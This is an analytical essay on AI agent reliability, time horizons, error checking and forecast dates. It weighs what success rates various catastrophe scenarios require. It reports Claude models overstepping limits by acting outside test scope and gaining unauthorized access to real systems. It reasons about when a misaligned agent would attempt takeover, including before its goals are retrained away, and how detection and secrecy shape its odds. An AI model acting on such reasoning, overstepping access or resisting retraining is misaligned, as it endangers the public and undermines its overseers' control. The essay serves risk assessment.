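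| Steps in the plan | Every failure ends it | One failure in 10 ends it | One failure in 100 ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 10 | 93.3% | 58% | 12% |
| 100 | 99.3% | 93.5% | 59% |

To have an even chance of completing a plan of ten or more steps, an agent needs odds of success on each attempt of about 1.44nq to 1, where n is the number of steps and q is the probability that a failure is fatal to the plan. A plan with ten times as many steps therefore requires about the same success rate if its failures are a tenth as likely to be fatal. When q falls from 1 to 0.1, the longest steps that give the example agent an even chance of completing a ten-step plan increase from 28 minutes to nearly 7 hours.

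These figures are optimistic, partly because they assume that a new attempt has the same chance of success as the first. GPT-5 never solves about a third of the tasks near its 50 percent horizon. If it can only repeat the same task, its overall chance of success at q = 0.1 is about 64 percent, not 91 percent. It would do better if it could switch to a different task that serves the same purpose.

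Undetected failures also count as fatal in this calculation, because they usually ruin whatever depends on them. The chance that a failure is fatal, q, may rise if an early failure makes people more alert. Suppose the first failure has a 10 percent chance of ending the plan and each later failure has a 50 percent chance. An agent that succeeds on half its attempts and can keep retrying then has an 80 percent chance of success overall.

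### Splitting a long task among fresh agents

A task that is too long for one agent can be split into pieces, each given to a fresh agent. Whether this helps depends on how the risk of failure changes during the task. Ord first proposed a constant hazard, which means the tenth hour is as risky as the first, and in that case splitting makes no difference.

On a Weibull curve with scale s and shape parameter k, a piece of length t/n succeeds with probability exp(−(t/(ns))^k). The chance that all n pieces succeed is

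exp(−n · (t/(ns))^k) = exp(−n^(1−k) · (t/s)^k),

which is the success rate of a single run raised to the power n^(1−k). When k is below 1, that power is greater than 1 and splitting makes things worse. With k = 0.6, which Ord gives as typical for AI agents, and ten pieces, the power is 10^0.4, or about 2.5, and a 50 percent chance becomes about 18 percent. If the hazard falls as a task goes on, the start is the most dangerous part, and ten fresh agents have to get through ten starts.

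The answer depends heavily on k. With k = 0.9, the 50 percent chance becomes 42 percent. With k = 2, a little below Zhao's estimate for GPT-5 from repeated runs, it becomes 93 percent.

Splitting a task between fresh agents lowers the success rate only if the hazard declines as an agent works through each task. Splitting makes no difference if the hazard is constant within each task and only appears to decline because easy and hard tasks are mixed, as in the earlier example. Both halves of an easy task are then easy and both halves of a hard task are hard, so two fresh agents doing half each would succeed as often as one agent doing the whole task.

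Zhao found no evidence that the hazard falls within tasks, which makes the 18 percent figure doubtful. His results don't show that splitting helps, either, because that would also require the first hour of a long task to behave like a one-hour task, which can't be tested with METR's data. A piece cut from a larger project may also be hard to do without understanding the rest, and the formula doesn't account for that.

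Even if k is 0.6, splitting a task into pieces can help when failures do little damage to the plan. The table compares two ways of doing a task ten times as long as an agent's 50% horizon, assuming that agents notice their failures and that a failed attempt at one piece is as likely to end the plan as a failed attempt at the whole task.

| Chance that a failure ends the plan | One agent, whole task | Ten agents, a tenth each |
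|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 40% | 39% |
| 1% | 87% | 91% |

In the last row, the ten agents also do only about a seventh as much work, because they lose one piece with each failure instead of the whole task.

In experiments, teams of agents do better than a single agent on some tasks and worse on others. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using the same tools and computing budget for each. On a planning game in which every move constrains the next, all the teams did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent. On financial analysis, which splits easily into separate parts, the best kind of team did 81 percent better.

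Kim and colleagues attribute the losses to messages between agents, which used up a budget that a single agent could spend on the problem. Teams also tended to do worse than single agents once the single agent succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time. This threshold is only a rough guide, because their statistical model explains less than 40 percent of the variation in performance.

### Buying reliability with checks

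A long plan can work with an unreliable agent if something catches its errors before they do harm. Aksu derives a simple rule for how much a check is worth. If the check's own mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, then for work that passes,

odds that it is correct = odds before the check × (chance of passing correct work)/(chance of passing wrong work).

When work fails a check, the agent redoes it. A check that passes 90 percent of correct work and 10 percent of wrong work multiplies the odds that the work is correct by 9, which raises a 50 percent success rate to 90 percent. A second check of the same quality, with independent errors, raises it to 98.8 percent, and a third to 99.9 percent. That is more than each step of a hundred-step plan needs for the plan to have an even chance of success. A check that passes correct and wrong work equally often doesn't raise the success rate, even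 if the agent repeats it many times.

Voting among several attempts can have a similar effect. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had a language model answer the same small question repeatedly until one answer was m votes ahead of every other. If the correct answer has probability p on each try and only one wrong answer competes with it, the correct answer wins with probability

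1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^m).

Voting with a margin of m raises the odds of a correct step to the power m. A model that errs once in 1,000 steps has essentially no chance of completing a million steps without voting. With a margin of three votes, it errs about once in a billion steps and has a 99.9 percent chance of finishing. The margin needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only a slightly larger margin. But voting helps only when the model is right more than half the time. If it is right 40 percent of the time, a margin of three lowers its success rate on each step to 23 percent.

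Meyerson and colleagues tested the method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks one at a time between three pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small and inexpensive OpenAI model, and made a separate set of calls for each move. Each call included only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. With a margin of three votes, the system solved the puzzle without an error, even though nobody would trust the model alone with a thousand steps.

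The puzzle suits this method unusually well. Its steps can be checked because each has one correct answer and the system compares votes before it makes a move. A wrong vote only requires another call to the model, so q is zero unless the wrong answer wins the vote. Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the strategy and decided in advance what counted as a step. They report promising early results from letting models break up multiplication problems themselves, but that is still far from planning a project whose steps nobody has listed.

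The errors also had to be nearly independent, and the experiment came closer to failing this requirement. In a trial on 10,000 random moves, two separate runs never got the same move wrong. In the full run, though, a few moves had much higher error rates than the rest for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced the problem by discarding answers that were too long or badly formatted, which are signs that the model's reasoning has gone wrong. Without this filter, the first two votes on a move were both wrong far more often than they would be if errors were independent.

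The method fails on a harder puzzle. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) used Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. They also supplied the strategy and made a separate call for each move, which generally worked better than asking for the whole solution at once. Most moves had almost no errors, but OpenAI's o4-mini got a few wrong more than half the time. Adding votes on those moves made the wrong answer more likely to win. With voting, o4-mini solved the puzzle 76 percent of the time with 11 pieces on each side and 16 percent with 12, although the longer version has only 25 more moves.

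Pushkin and Abbé got further by isolating the steps less. When votes on a move disagreed, their system had the model predict the next eight moves instead of one, so that a wrong move could lead to a visible contradiction. It then combined predictions from neighboring positions. With this method, o4-mini solved versions with up to 13 pieces on each side. A plan's overall success rate can therefore depend on its few hardest steps, which don't show up in an average success rate per step.

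### When the checkers share the agent's mistakes

Different models found different moves hard in Checkers Jumping, so Pushkin and Abbé suggest that combining models could help. On questions of judgment, however, models resemble one another much more than this would suggest. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked panels of models which of two responses was better and measured how often the models erred on the same examples. If the errors of any two judges have an average correlation of ρ, a panel of n judges carries about as much information as

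n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For their main panel, ten judges built from five small open models, ρ was 0.21, which makes the ten worth about 3.5.

The best models were more accurate, but their errors were less independent. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies and were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A majority vote of the three was right 93.3 percent of the time, barely better than one judge alone. It would have been right about 98 percent of the time if their errors had been independent. Some of the shared errors may come from mislabeled examples, where judges that answer correctly are marked wrong, so the true correlation could be lower.

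Other studies support this. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine models from seven families were worth about two independent votes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that more accurate models agree more when they are wrong.

Voting can even be less accurate than using the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 percent correctly. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent of the questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time.

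Errors that the agent and its checkers share limit what checking can achieve. If each step has a 1 percent chance of containing a mistake that every checker misses, a plan of 100 steps succeeds at most 37 percent of the time (0.99^100), no matter how many checkers there are. A check that doesn't rely on a model's judgment, such as running a program to see whether it works, avoids much of this problem. Plans whose steps have quick, mechanical tests are therefore the ones in which an agent with a short 99 percent horizon could still be very reliable.

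### Teams that check less

All of this assumes that somebody does the checking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that agents often check less when they work in a team. In one task, either a single agent or a team of nine built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the team, a manager divided the work among eight coders. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95 percent of cases and kept costs low, but no program could do both.

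The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agents' programs. The gap was 59 percentage points with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less with two weaker models. The gap didn't always grow with capability. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

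To find the reason, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the agents' records. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, less likely to discover that it was missing patients, and less likely to fix the problem once they found it. Across all five models, single agents caught about 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than teams. Adjusting for those three behaviors reduced the difference to 4 points. The behaviors explained much less of the gap in the recommender task.

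This is indirect evidence about reliability. The goals conflicted, so a team that caught fewer cases may have given more weight to cost rather than made a mistake. All the models were also versions of Claude. But the failure to test the finished program matters for any plan that agents divide among themselves. Each coder can do its part correctly while no one checks whether the parts work together, and the problem would not show up in the success rates of the separate steps.

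Adding reviewers did not reliably close the gap, even when they were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. The most dependable remedy was both to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work and to make one coder responsible for the safety of the finished program, with authority to change any part of it.

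## Which success rate different catastrophe scenarios require

Some uses of AI, such as an autopilot, require more than 99 percent reliability, while others, such as making scientific breakthroughs, could be transformative at any success rate. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses this contrast to argue that benchmark scores cannot show how much better one AI system is than another. Catastrophe scenarios also differ in the success rate they require, depending on what counts as an attempt, the consequences of a failure and whether the agent can try again.

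| Scenario | One attempt | Cost of a failure | Repeated attempts? | Relevant horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research | A code change or experiment | Computing time and a check | Yes | 50% or lower, if checks are cheap |
| A single bid for control | A whole plan | Exposure and shutdown | No | Well above 50% for each step |
| Many agents, many attempts | One agent's try | Little, unless someone notices | Yes | Far below 50% |
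| Gradual handover of work | A piece of work nobody reviews | Damage to whoever relied on it | Yes | Often 95% or higher |
| Harm from the failures themselves | Any task in a risky setting | The harm itself | Yes | None |

### AI that speeds up AI research

AI systems might help build their successors so quickly that safety research and institutions cannot keep up. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that faster research could bring destructive capabilities before the defenses against them, although it could also speed up the defenses. In this scenario, an attempt is one piece of research work. Most failures waste some computing time and take effort to notice, but they don't prevent another attempt.

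Suppose a task takes a researcher one day, and checking an agent's version takes a fraction c of a day. If the agent succeeds with probability p and the researcher redoes every failed task herself, each task takes her

c + (1 − p) days.

Using the agent saves time on average if its chance of success is greater than the fraction of the task's usual working time that checking takes. For example, if a task takes a person a day and checking the agent's work takes a tenth of a day, an agent that succeeds one time in five still saves time.

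Large speed-ups require high success rates if the researcher has to redo the agent's failures. With the same checking time, she works about 1.7 times as fast if the agent succeeds 50 percent of the time, 3.3 times as fast at 80 percent and 9 times as fast at 99 percent. But if she has more ideas than time, she can drop the failures. She then completes p/c tasks a day, which is five at a 50 percent success rate. If an automatic test also cuts her checking time to a hundredth of a day, an agent that succeeds one time in ten makes her ten times as productive.

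The best evidence on whether unreliable agents can speed up research in practice is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had eleven weeks of access to internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

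The estimate is rough. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. In the public version of a document in August, Anthropic had said that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put it just below two and called a larger factor plausible.

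METR found this acceleration even though AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. Anthropic also tested whether its models could substitute for its researchers, and scores ranged from 50.3 percent for Claude Mythos 5 to 62.8 percent for an unreleased model, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. These findings fit the idea that a success rate of around 50 percent is enough to speed up research. They don't prove it, because a test score is not a success rate on everyday research tasks, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

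A twofold acceleration may also require more reliability than it seems. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that for overall progress to double, individual researchers must speed up by much more than a factor of two. Progress comes from both better algorithms and larger training runs, so doubling it through algorithms alone means improving them two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes labor and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and computing power grows no faster than before, tripling the pace takes nine times the labor (3²). Cotra's best guess is about tenfold, because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

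If researchers redid every failed task themselves, a tenfold speed-up would require agents to succeed at least 90 percent of the time, even if checking their work took no time. So if Cotra is right, either agents are already very reliable at the tasks researchers give them, or researchers drop most of the failed tasks or have agents retry them. METR's lower estimate of 1.4 is easier to reconcile with 50 percent reliability because, by Cotra's method, it requires only two to three times the labor.

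Other parts of research can also limit the speed-up. Kwa points out that if work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, speeding up coding can increase even the amount of code only up to a limit. If that other work originally took half of researchers' time, the limit is a doubling.

Much of this other work is hard to check. Newsroom America gives the example of choosing a new research direction, since it may take a long time to find out whether the choice was good. In METR's November update, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In safety research, a system that hides its misbehavior can also make a failed safety method look successful. For work like this, 50 percent reliability is not enough, because the researcher may not find out which attempts failed. It is also not enough for a large training run, which is too expensive to repeat casually even if its result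 is easy to measure.

But a task's verifiability can change. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. Researchers can easily test this kind of judgment.

AI also doesn't have to automate all research to be dangerous. METR (2026) objected that Anthropic's February risk report overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research. That week, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.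 Cotra concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic had already met it.

### A single bid for control

Suppose instead that a misaligned system tries to take control irreversibly. Failing at an important step would expose it. Its developer could then shut it down and check every other copy for the same goals, so there may be no second attempt.

Such a plan requires secrecy as well as competence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses irreversible threats separately from reversible ones, and one of its main claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview lists secret keeping and "careful and decisive action" among the relevant capabilities. METR's ordinary time horizon doesn't measure secrecy, because an agent can pass a task while leaving a full record of what it did. An agent with a 95 percent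 chance of completing each of 20 steps has a 36 percent chance of completing them all. If it also has a 95 percent chance of going unnoticed at each step, its chance of completing them all unnoticed is 13 percent.

The reliability needed at each step depends on the overall chance of success that the system, or the person assessing the risk, uses as a threshold. The table shows the reliability needed per step for a plan of 20 independent steps with no retries. The last column uses METR's logistic curve and the example agent from earlier, which has horizons of 10 hours at 50 percent and 2 hours at 80 percent.

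| Chance that the whole plan succeeds | Success rate needed on each step | Longest step the agent can manage |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.5% | about 80 seconds |
| 50% | 96.6% | 12 minutes |
| 5% | 86% | 72 minutes |

Even a 5 percent chance of completing the plan requires far better than 50 percent reliability on each step. A 90 percent chance requires almost perfect reliability on those steps, whereas an agent that could take control 5 percent of the time can still fail at much longer ones.

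The current case that catastrophic risk from misalignment is low relies heavily on what agents cannot do. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. The review was fairly lightweight, and its only source was Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Anthropic had raised its own rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the document.

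Anyone who argues that an AI agent is safe because its capabilities are limited has to specify how often it must succeed to count as capable. An agent that would fail at a takeover 19 times out of 20 is incapable of one in the everyday sense, but few people would accept a 5 percent chance that it succeeds.

### Many agents making many attempts

If a company runs thousands of copies of an agent, an approach that almost always fails may still succeed at least once. For N independent attempts to have an even chance of at least one success, each needs a success rate of only about 0.69/N. With 1,000 attempts, that is about 0.07 percent.

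The corresponding time horizon is almost impossible to estimate. For the example agent, the 0.07 percent horizon is about 280 hours on the Weibull curve and about 46,000 hours, or 23 years of full-time work, on the logistic curve. METR added far longer tasks to its suite in November, but measuring a success rate that low would take thousands of runs at each task length. Agents may also have no chance of completing many long tasks, in which case neither curve applies.

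Copies of the same model also tend to fail for the same reasons. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the model can find a way to carry out some plan. If it can, each attempt succeeds 1 percent of the time. Otherwise, every attempt fails. The average success rate is 0.05 percent. With 1,000 independent attempts at that rate, the chance of at least one success would be 39 percent. Because these attempts share the same cause of failure, the chance is 5 percent, and further attempts hardly raise it.

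The attempts must also escape notice. If agents make them one after another, and each failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading people to stop the rest, a success rate of 0.1 percent per attempt gives only about even odds of ever succeeding. Simultaneous attempts can avoid this problem, since the first failure may come to light too late to stop the others, but they also make a pattern easier to spot.

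OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. METR's investigation examined how the agents collaborated, so the break-in does not show how often independent attempts succeed.

A low success rate is enough for a catastrophe when AI agents can make many varied attempts that require few resources, and when failed attempts go unnoticed. Running thousands of copies of an agent increases the number of attempts but not their variety.

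### Gradual handover of important work

Control could also pass to AI systems without any attack, if people gradually hand over decisions they can no longer follow or take back. In this scenario, an attempt is a piece of work that someone relies on without reviewing. People choose whether to hand the work over, so their standards determine the success rate the systems need.

If using an agent saves an amount s on each task, and an unnoticed failure costs D, then unreviewed use pays when the failure rate satisfies

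1 − p < s/D.

If an error costs 50 times what the agent saves, the agent therefore needs a success rate above 98 percent. METR's January post gave the same figure for some critical work. Anthropic's practice also suggests that people will not use agents without review until the agents are reliable. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* notes that Anthropic staff inspect code and verify results in high-risk internal work because they do not fully trust the model.

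But people may hand over work too early. They judge an agent by the failures they notice, so one whose mistakes stay hidden can seem dependable enough. Competition can also put those who wait at a disadvantage. Review can get worse after adoption, since researchers who stop writing code may lose the detailed knowledge they need to find errors in it. Chan and colleagues use the term "oversight gap" for the difference between the oversight AI research needs and what it gets. They propose tracking both the use of AI in high-stakes decisions and the defects people find in its work, because a rise in both would be worrying.

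High reliability does not make the handover safe, either. A misaligned system could do excellent work for years and still misuse its position later. The 95% or 99% horizon helps predict when people will be willing to depend on agents, but not whether they can be trusted with irreversible decisions.

### Harm caused by the failures themselves

Some scenarios don't require an agent to succeed at anything. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report says harm could come from models that pursue dangerous goals strategically and persistently, from models that do so only occasionally, or from more innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. Time horizons are little help in predicting when harm from mistakes becomes possible, because an agent can cause it as soon as someone gives it a high-stakes job.

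The expected number of harmful failures is the number of tasks multiplied by the failure rate, the chance that nobody catches a failure, and the chance that an uncaught failure does harm. More reliable agents can increase this total if people use them more, so reliability reduces the danger only if the failure rate falls by a larger factor than risky use grows. For example, an agent that fails on 10 percent of 1,000 tasks fails 100 times, while one that fails on 1 percent of 100,000 tasks fails 1,000 times.

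Success at a task can also be harmful. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's usual cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people and organizations. That is 21 percent of runs, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 11 to 35 percent if the runs were independent. Scoring the task only as pass or fail wouldn't have revealed these actions.

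The estimated rate of such incidents depends on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. In all four, the model had been told that it was in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases among about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought the model might have had internet access, or about one in 47,000. It found no other cases as severe in a scan of about 481 million transcripts, which works out at one incident per 120 million, but most of those transcripts came from settings where an agent had little opportunity to cause this kind of harm.

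The wide differences between these figures show how much a rate depends on what counts as an attempt. To estimate risk from agents with internet access, we should count only the runs in which they could reach real systems. None of these figures estimates the chance of a catastrophe.

### An agent's threshold and society's tolerance

People who disagree about which time horizon matters may be answering different questions. Some may be asking how likely success must be before a misaligned agent would find an attempt worthwhile, and others how large a chance of catastrophe society should accept.

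Take an agent that cares only about getting control. Give success a value of 1, failure a value of 0, and let w be the value of waiting. If P is its chance of success now, an attempt is worthwhile when

P > w.

Suppose the agent expects a 50 percent chance of success if it waits a year, and an 80 percent chance that its goals will survive until then. Waiting gives it a 40 percent chance of a takeover that serves its current goals, so it should attempt one now only if P, its chance of succeeding now, is above 40 percent. If frequent retraining leaves its goals only a 10 percent chance of surviving, the threshold falls to 5 percent.

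Society's question also involves the chance that an agent makes an attempt at all. If that chance is a, and society accepts at most a probability ε of catastrophe over some period, then an attempt's chance of success must satisfy

P ≤ ε/a.

If there is a 20 percent chance of an attempt and society tolerates a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, the highest acceptable success rate is 5 percent. The relevant measure is the 5% horizon, the length of plan the agent could complete one time in twenty. For the example agent, this is about 80 hours on the Weibull curve and 305 hours on the logistic curve, or 8 to 30 times its 50% horizon. A plan much longer than the agent's 50% horizon can therefore still carry more risk than society accepts.

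The 5 percent comes from the invented values of a and ε. A tolerance of one in 1,000 would lower the acceptable success rate to 0.5 percent, and stronger evidence that the agent is aligned would raise the acceptable rate by lowering a. P should be the agent's chance of completing the whole plan. In the 20-step example, a 5 percent chance of completing the plan required 86 percent reliability on each step.

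A short 50% horizon is reassuring about plans that need at least 50 percent reliability on longer tasks, but less so about plans that need only an occasional success. METR cited a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes when it judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk improvement on earlier models. The judgment covered both automated AI research and rogue replication, in which an agent spreads copies of itself beyond human control. With the slope of 0.84 that fits all models together, this model's 5% horizon would be about 90 hours. METR's conclusion doesn't depend on the horizon alone, because it also found no risk-critical changes in how OpenAI had trained the model. Replicating may also take more than 90 hours of skilled work.

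### The case for high thresholds

The argument for high thresholds starts from the claim that taking control would require a long chain of different steps. That seems likely for most plans, given how many people and institutions could resist. Proponents of low thresholds can reply that agents need a much lower success rate if they can retry steps, choose among several routes or check their work with a quick test. This reply is strongest for the technical parts of a plan, since persuading a particular person or acting before a defender responds may allow only one attempt.

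The argument also assumes that people would notice failures and respond. Sometimes they would, and one exposed attempt could lead a developer to withdraw every copy of the model. But unreliable agents make many unintentional mistakes, and a failed attempt at something harmful may look like one of them. An investigator who sees hundreds of strange errors a day has little reason to treat one more as evidence of a plan. So although unreliability makes a misaligned agent more likely to fail, it may also make each failure less likely to reveal the misalignment.

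The argument also assumes that a misaligned system knows its odds and waits until they are good. A patient system with stable goals would probably wait, especially if it expected to become more capable. But Anthropic's category of models that only occasionally pursue dangerous goals includes systems that may never weigh their odds. A system could also overestimate its chances. In the UK tests, Mythos 5 acted outside its instructions in runs that evaluators could examine afterward, which a system carefully waiting for an opportunity would not do. Those actions were not attempts to take control, though, so they are weak evidence about how a system would behave when the stakes are much higher.

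Together, these premises support the view that an agent would need high reliability on each step of a secret, irreversible plan. Ignoring an agent until it has a high chance of completing the whole plan would still require confidence that no misaligned agent will try earlier.

### The case for low thresholds

The opposing argument is that companies run agents so many times that even a rare success becomes likely. Companies do run agents that often, but the conclusion also requires the attempts to be reasonably independent, and copies of one model share many weaknesses. In the earlier example, shared weaknesses cut the chance of at least one success from 39 percent to 5 percent. Using different models, instructions and targets would make the attempts more varied.

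It also assumes that one success is enough. This is true by definition for an irreversible catastrophe, but most successful attempts would achieve something smaller, such as access to one computer. Defenders could then respond, and the system would have to succeed again at the next stage. The low success rate applies to the whole route to catastrophe, including everything after the first success.

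The most distinctive premise is that a misaligned system might act even when it will probably fail. A system that expects its developer to replace it soon has little to lose, so by the comparison of P with w, even a 5 percent chance of success can be worth taking. However, this requires the system to care about outcomes beyond its own replacement and to pursue them consistently, and nobody has shown that current models do. The system might also expect its successor to share its goals, which would make waiting more attractive. Both objections make an early attempt less likely, but they don't justify setting its probability to zero.

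An agent that acts on a 5 percent chance of success fails about 19 times out of 20. If people recognize the failures, they get a warning while agents are still weak. An agent that waits until it has a 90 percent chance may give no warning at all. So a long period without known attempts should reassure people much less about patient agents than about impatient ones.

The last premise is that society should accept only a very small chance of a permanent catastrophe. One objection is that every powerful technology carries some risk, and that a low enough tolerance would forbid useful systems because of extrapolated curves. This objection affects how small ε should be and how much evidence should be needed to act. It doesn't justify using a 50 percent success rate, because nobody proposes to accept a 50 percent chance of catastrophe each time an agent makes an attempt.

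The argument from society's tolerance holds even if misaligned systems are patient and their plans are long. The low thresholds, applied to the whole plan, are therefore the better starting point for deciding whether to deploy an agent. The high thresholds are still needed to estimate the plan's chance of success. An assessor who used a 5% horizon for each of 20 steps would be assuming that the agent had about a one in 10²⁶ chance of completing them all.

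## How the choice of success rate moves forecast dates

A forecaster can use METR's trend to estimate when agents will be able to complete a scenario's tasks, given the length of the tasks and the success rate they require. Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so if the 80% horizon stays five times shorter than the 50% horizon, it reaches any given length a fixed number of months later.

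### The delay formula

Suppose the 50% horizon doubles every D months and is r times as long as the horizon at the success rate a scenario needs. On the day the 50% horizon reaches a length L, the other horizon is only L/r. It still has to grow r-fold, which takes log₂(r) doublings, so

delay = D · log₂(r).

The formula does not include the task length L, so the wait between 50 and 80 percent reliability is the same for one-hour tasks as for month-long ones.

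The best estimate is that the 50% horizon is about 5 times as long as the 80% horizon, a gap of 2.3 doublings. At the seven-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues found, the 80% horizon reaches a given length 16 months after the 50% horizon does. Growth has since sped up. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* put it at tenfold a year in early 2026, which means a doubling about every 3.6 months and a delay of 8 months.

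The table gives the delay for other success rates, using the curves fitted earlier to an agent with horizons of 10 hours and 2 hours.

| Success rate needed | Curve | Horizon compared with the 50% horizon | Date at a 7-month doubling time | Date at 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Logistic | 13 times longer | 26 months earlier | 13 months earlier |
| 10% | Weibull | 5.5 times longer | 17 months earlier | 9 months earlier |
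| 80% | Either | 5 times shorter | 16 months later | 8 months later |
| 90% | Logistic | 13 times shorter | 26 months later | 13 months later |
| 99% | Constant hazard | 69 times shorter | 43 months later | 22 months later |
| 99% | Logistic | 207 times shorter | 54 months later | 28 months later |
| 99% | Weibull | about 410 times shorter | 61 months later | 31 months later |

The three estimates of the 99 percent horizon differ by a factor of six, but the resulting dates differ by only 9 to 18 months, because the formula takes the logarithm of the ratio. A forecast date can therefore be fairly accurate even when the 99 percent horizon used to calculate it is very uncertain.

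Faster progress halves the delay without changing the ratio, so agents are no more dependable for their level of ability. But people have less time to prepare between seeing agents succeed at a task half the time and having agents that can do it dependably.

Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, 3.8 doublings short of a working month (167 hours). If horizons double every 3.6 months and the 50% horizon stays five times as long as the 80% horizon, agents would complete half of month-long tasks by spring 2027, 80% by the end of 2027 and, on the logistic curve, 99% by mid-2029. If horizons double every seven months instead, the three dates would be spring 2028, autumn 2029 and late 2032.

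If a scenario needs only a 10 percent success rate, the 50% horizon gives a date that is too late. On the logistic curve, Claude Opus 4.6 already had a 10% horizon of about 154 hours, so agents would have reached 10 percent on month-long tasks by March 2026, a year before the projected date for 50 percent. The Weibull curve puts the 10 percent date in the summer of 2026. No suite has the tasks to check either date, but the model's results on long tasks show how much the required success rate matters. Cotra counts 19 software tasks in METR's suite that would take a person more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

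### If the ratio changes

The formula assumes that the ratio is constant. If it changes, r is the ratio on the later date, because that is when the more reliable horizon reaches L and the 50% horizon is r times L.

If slopes steepen from 0.86 to 1, so that agents fail less on short tasks relative to long ones, the ratio of the 50 percent to the 80 percent horizon falls from 5 to 4, and the 80 percent delay falls from 16 months to 14 (from 8 to 7 at the faster pace). The 99 percent delay on the logistic curve falls more, from 54 months to 46 (from 28 to 24 at the faster pace). If slopes instead flatten to 0.7, the 80 percent delay grows to 20 months (10 at the faster pace) and the 99 percent delay to 66 months (34 at the faster pace).

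In a 2025 comparison of different kinds of task, METR found that weak and strong models had similar slopes on its own task suite and on competitive programming problems. On two other benchmarks, which test graduate-level science and questions about videos, the slope flattened as models approached the top score. METR has not established why, though mislabeled science questions may be part of the reason.

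METR's own 50 and 80 percent trends also seemed to diverge in early 2026, which a commenter on *METR Time Horizons* found odd because the two had always moved together. Much of the divergence came from how METR fitted the curve, so a steady ratio between the two horizons remains the best assumption for 80 percent forecasts. Assuming a steady ratio is much less safe at 99 percent, because if reliability had a ceiling below that level, no date could be forecast until the ceiling rose.

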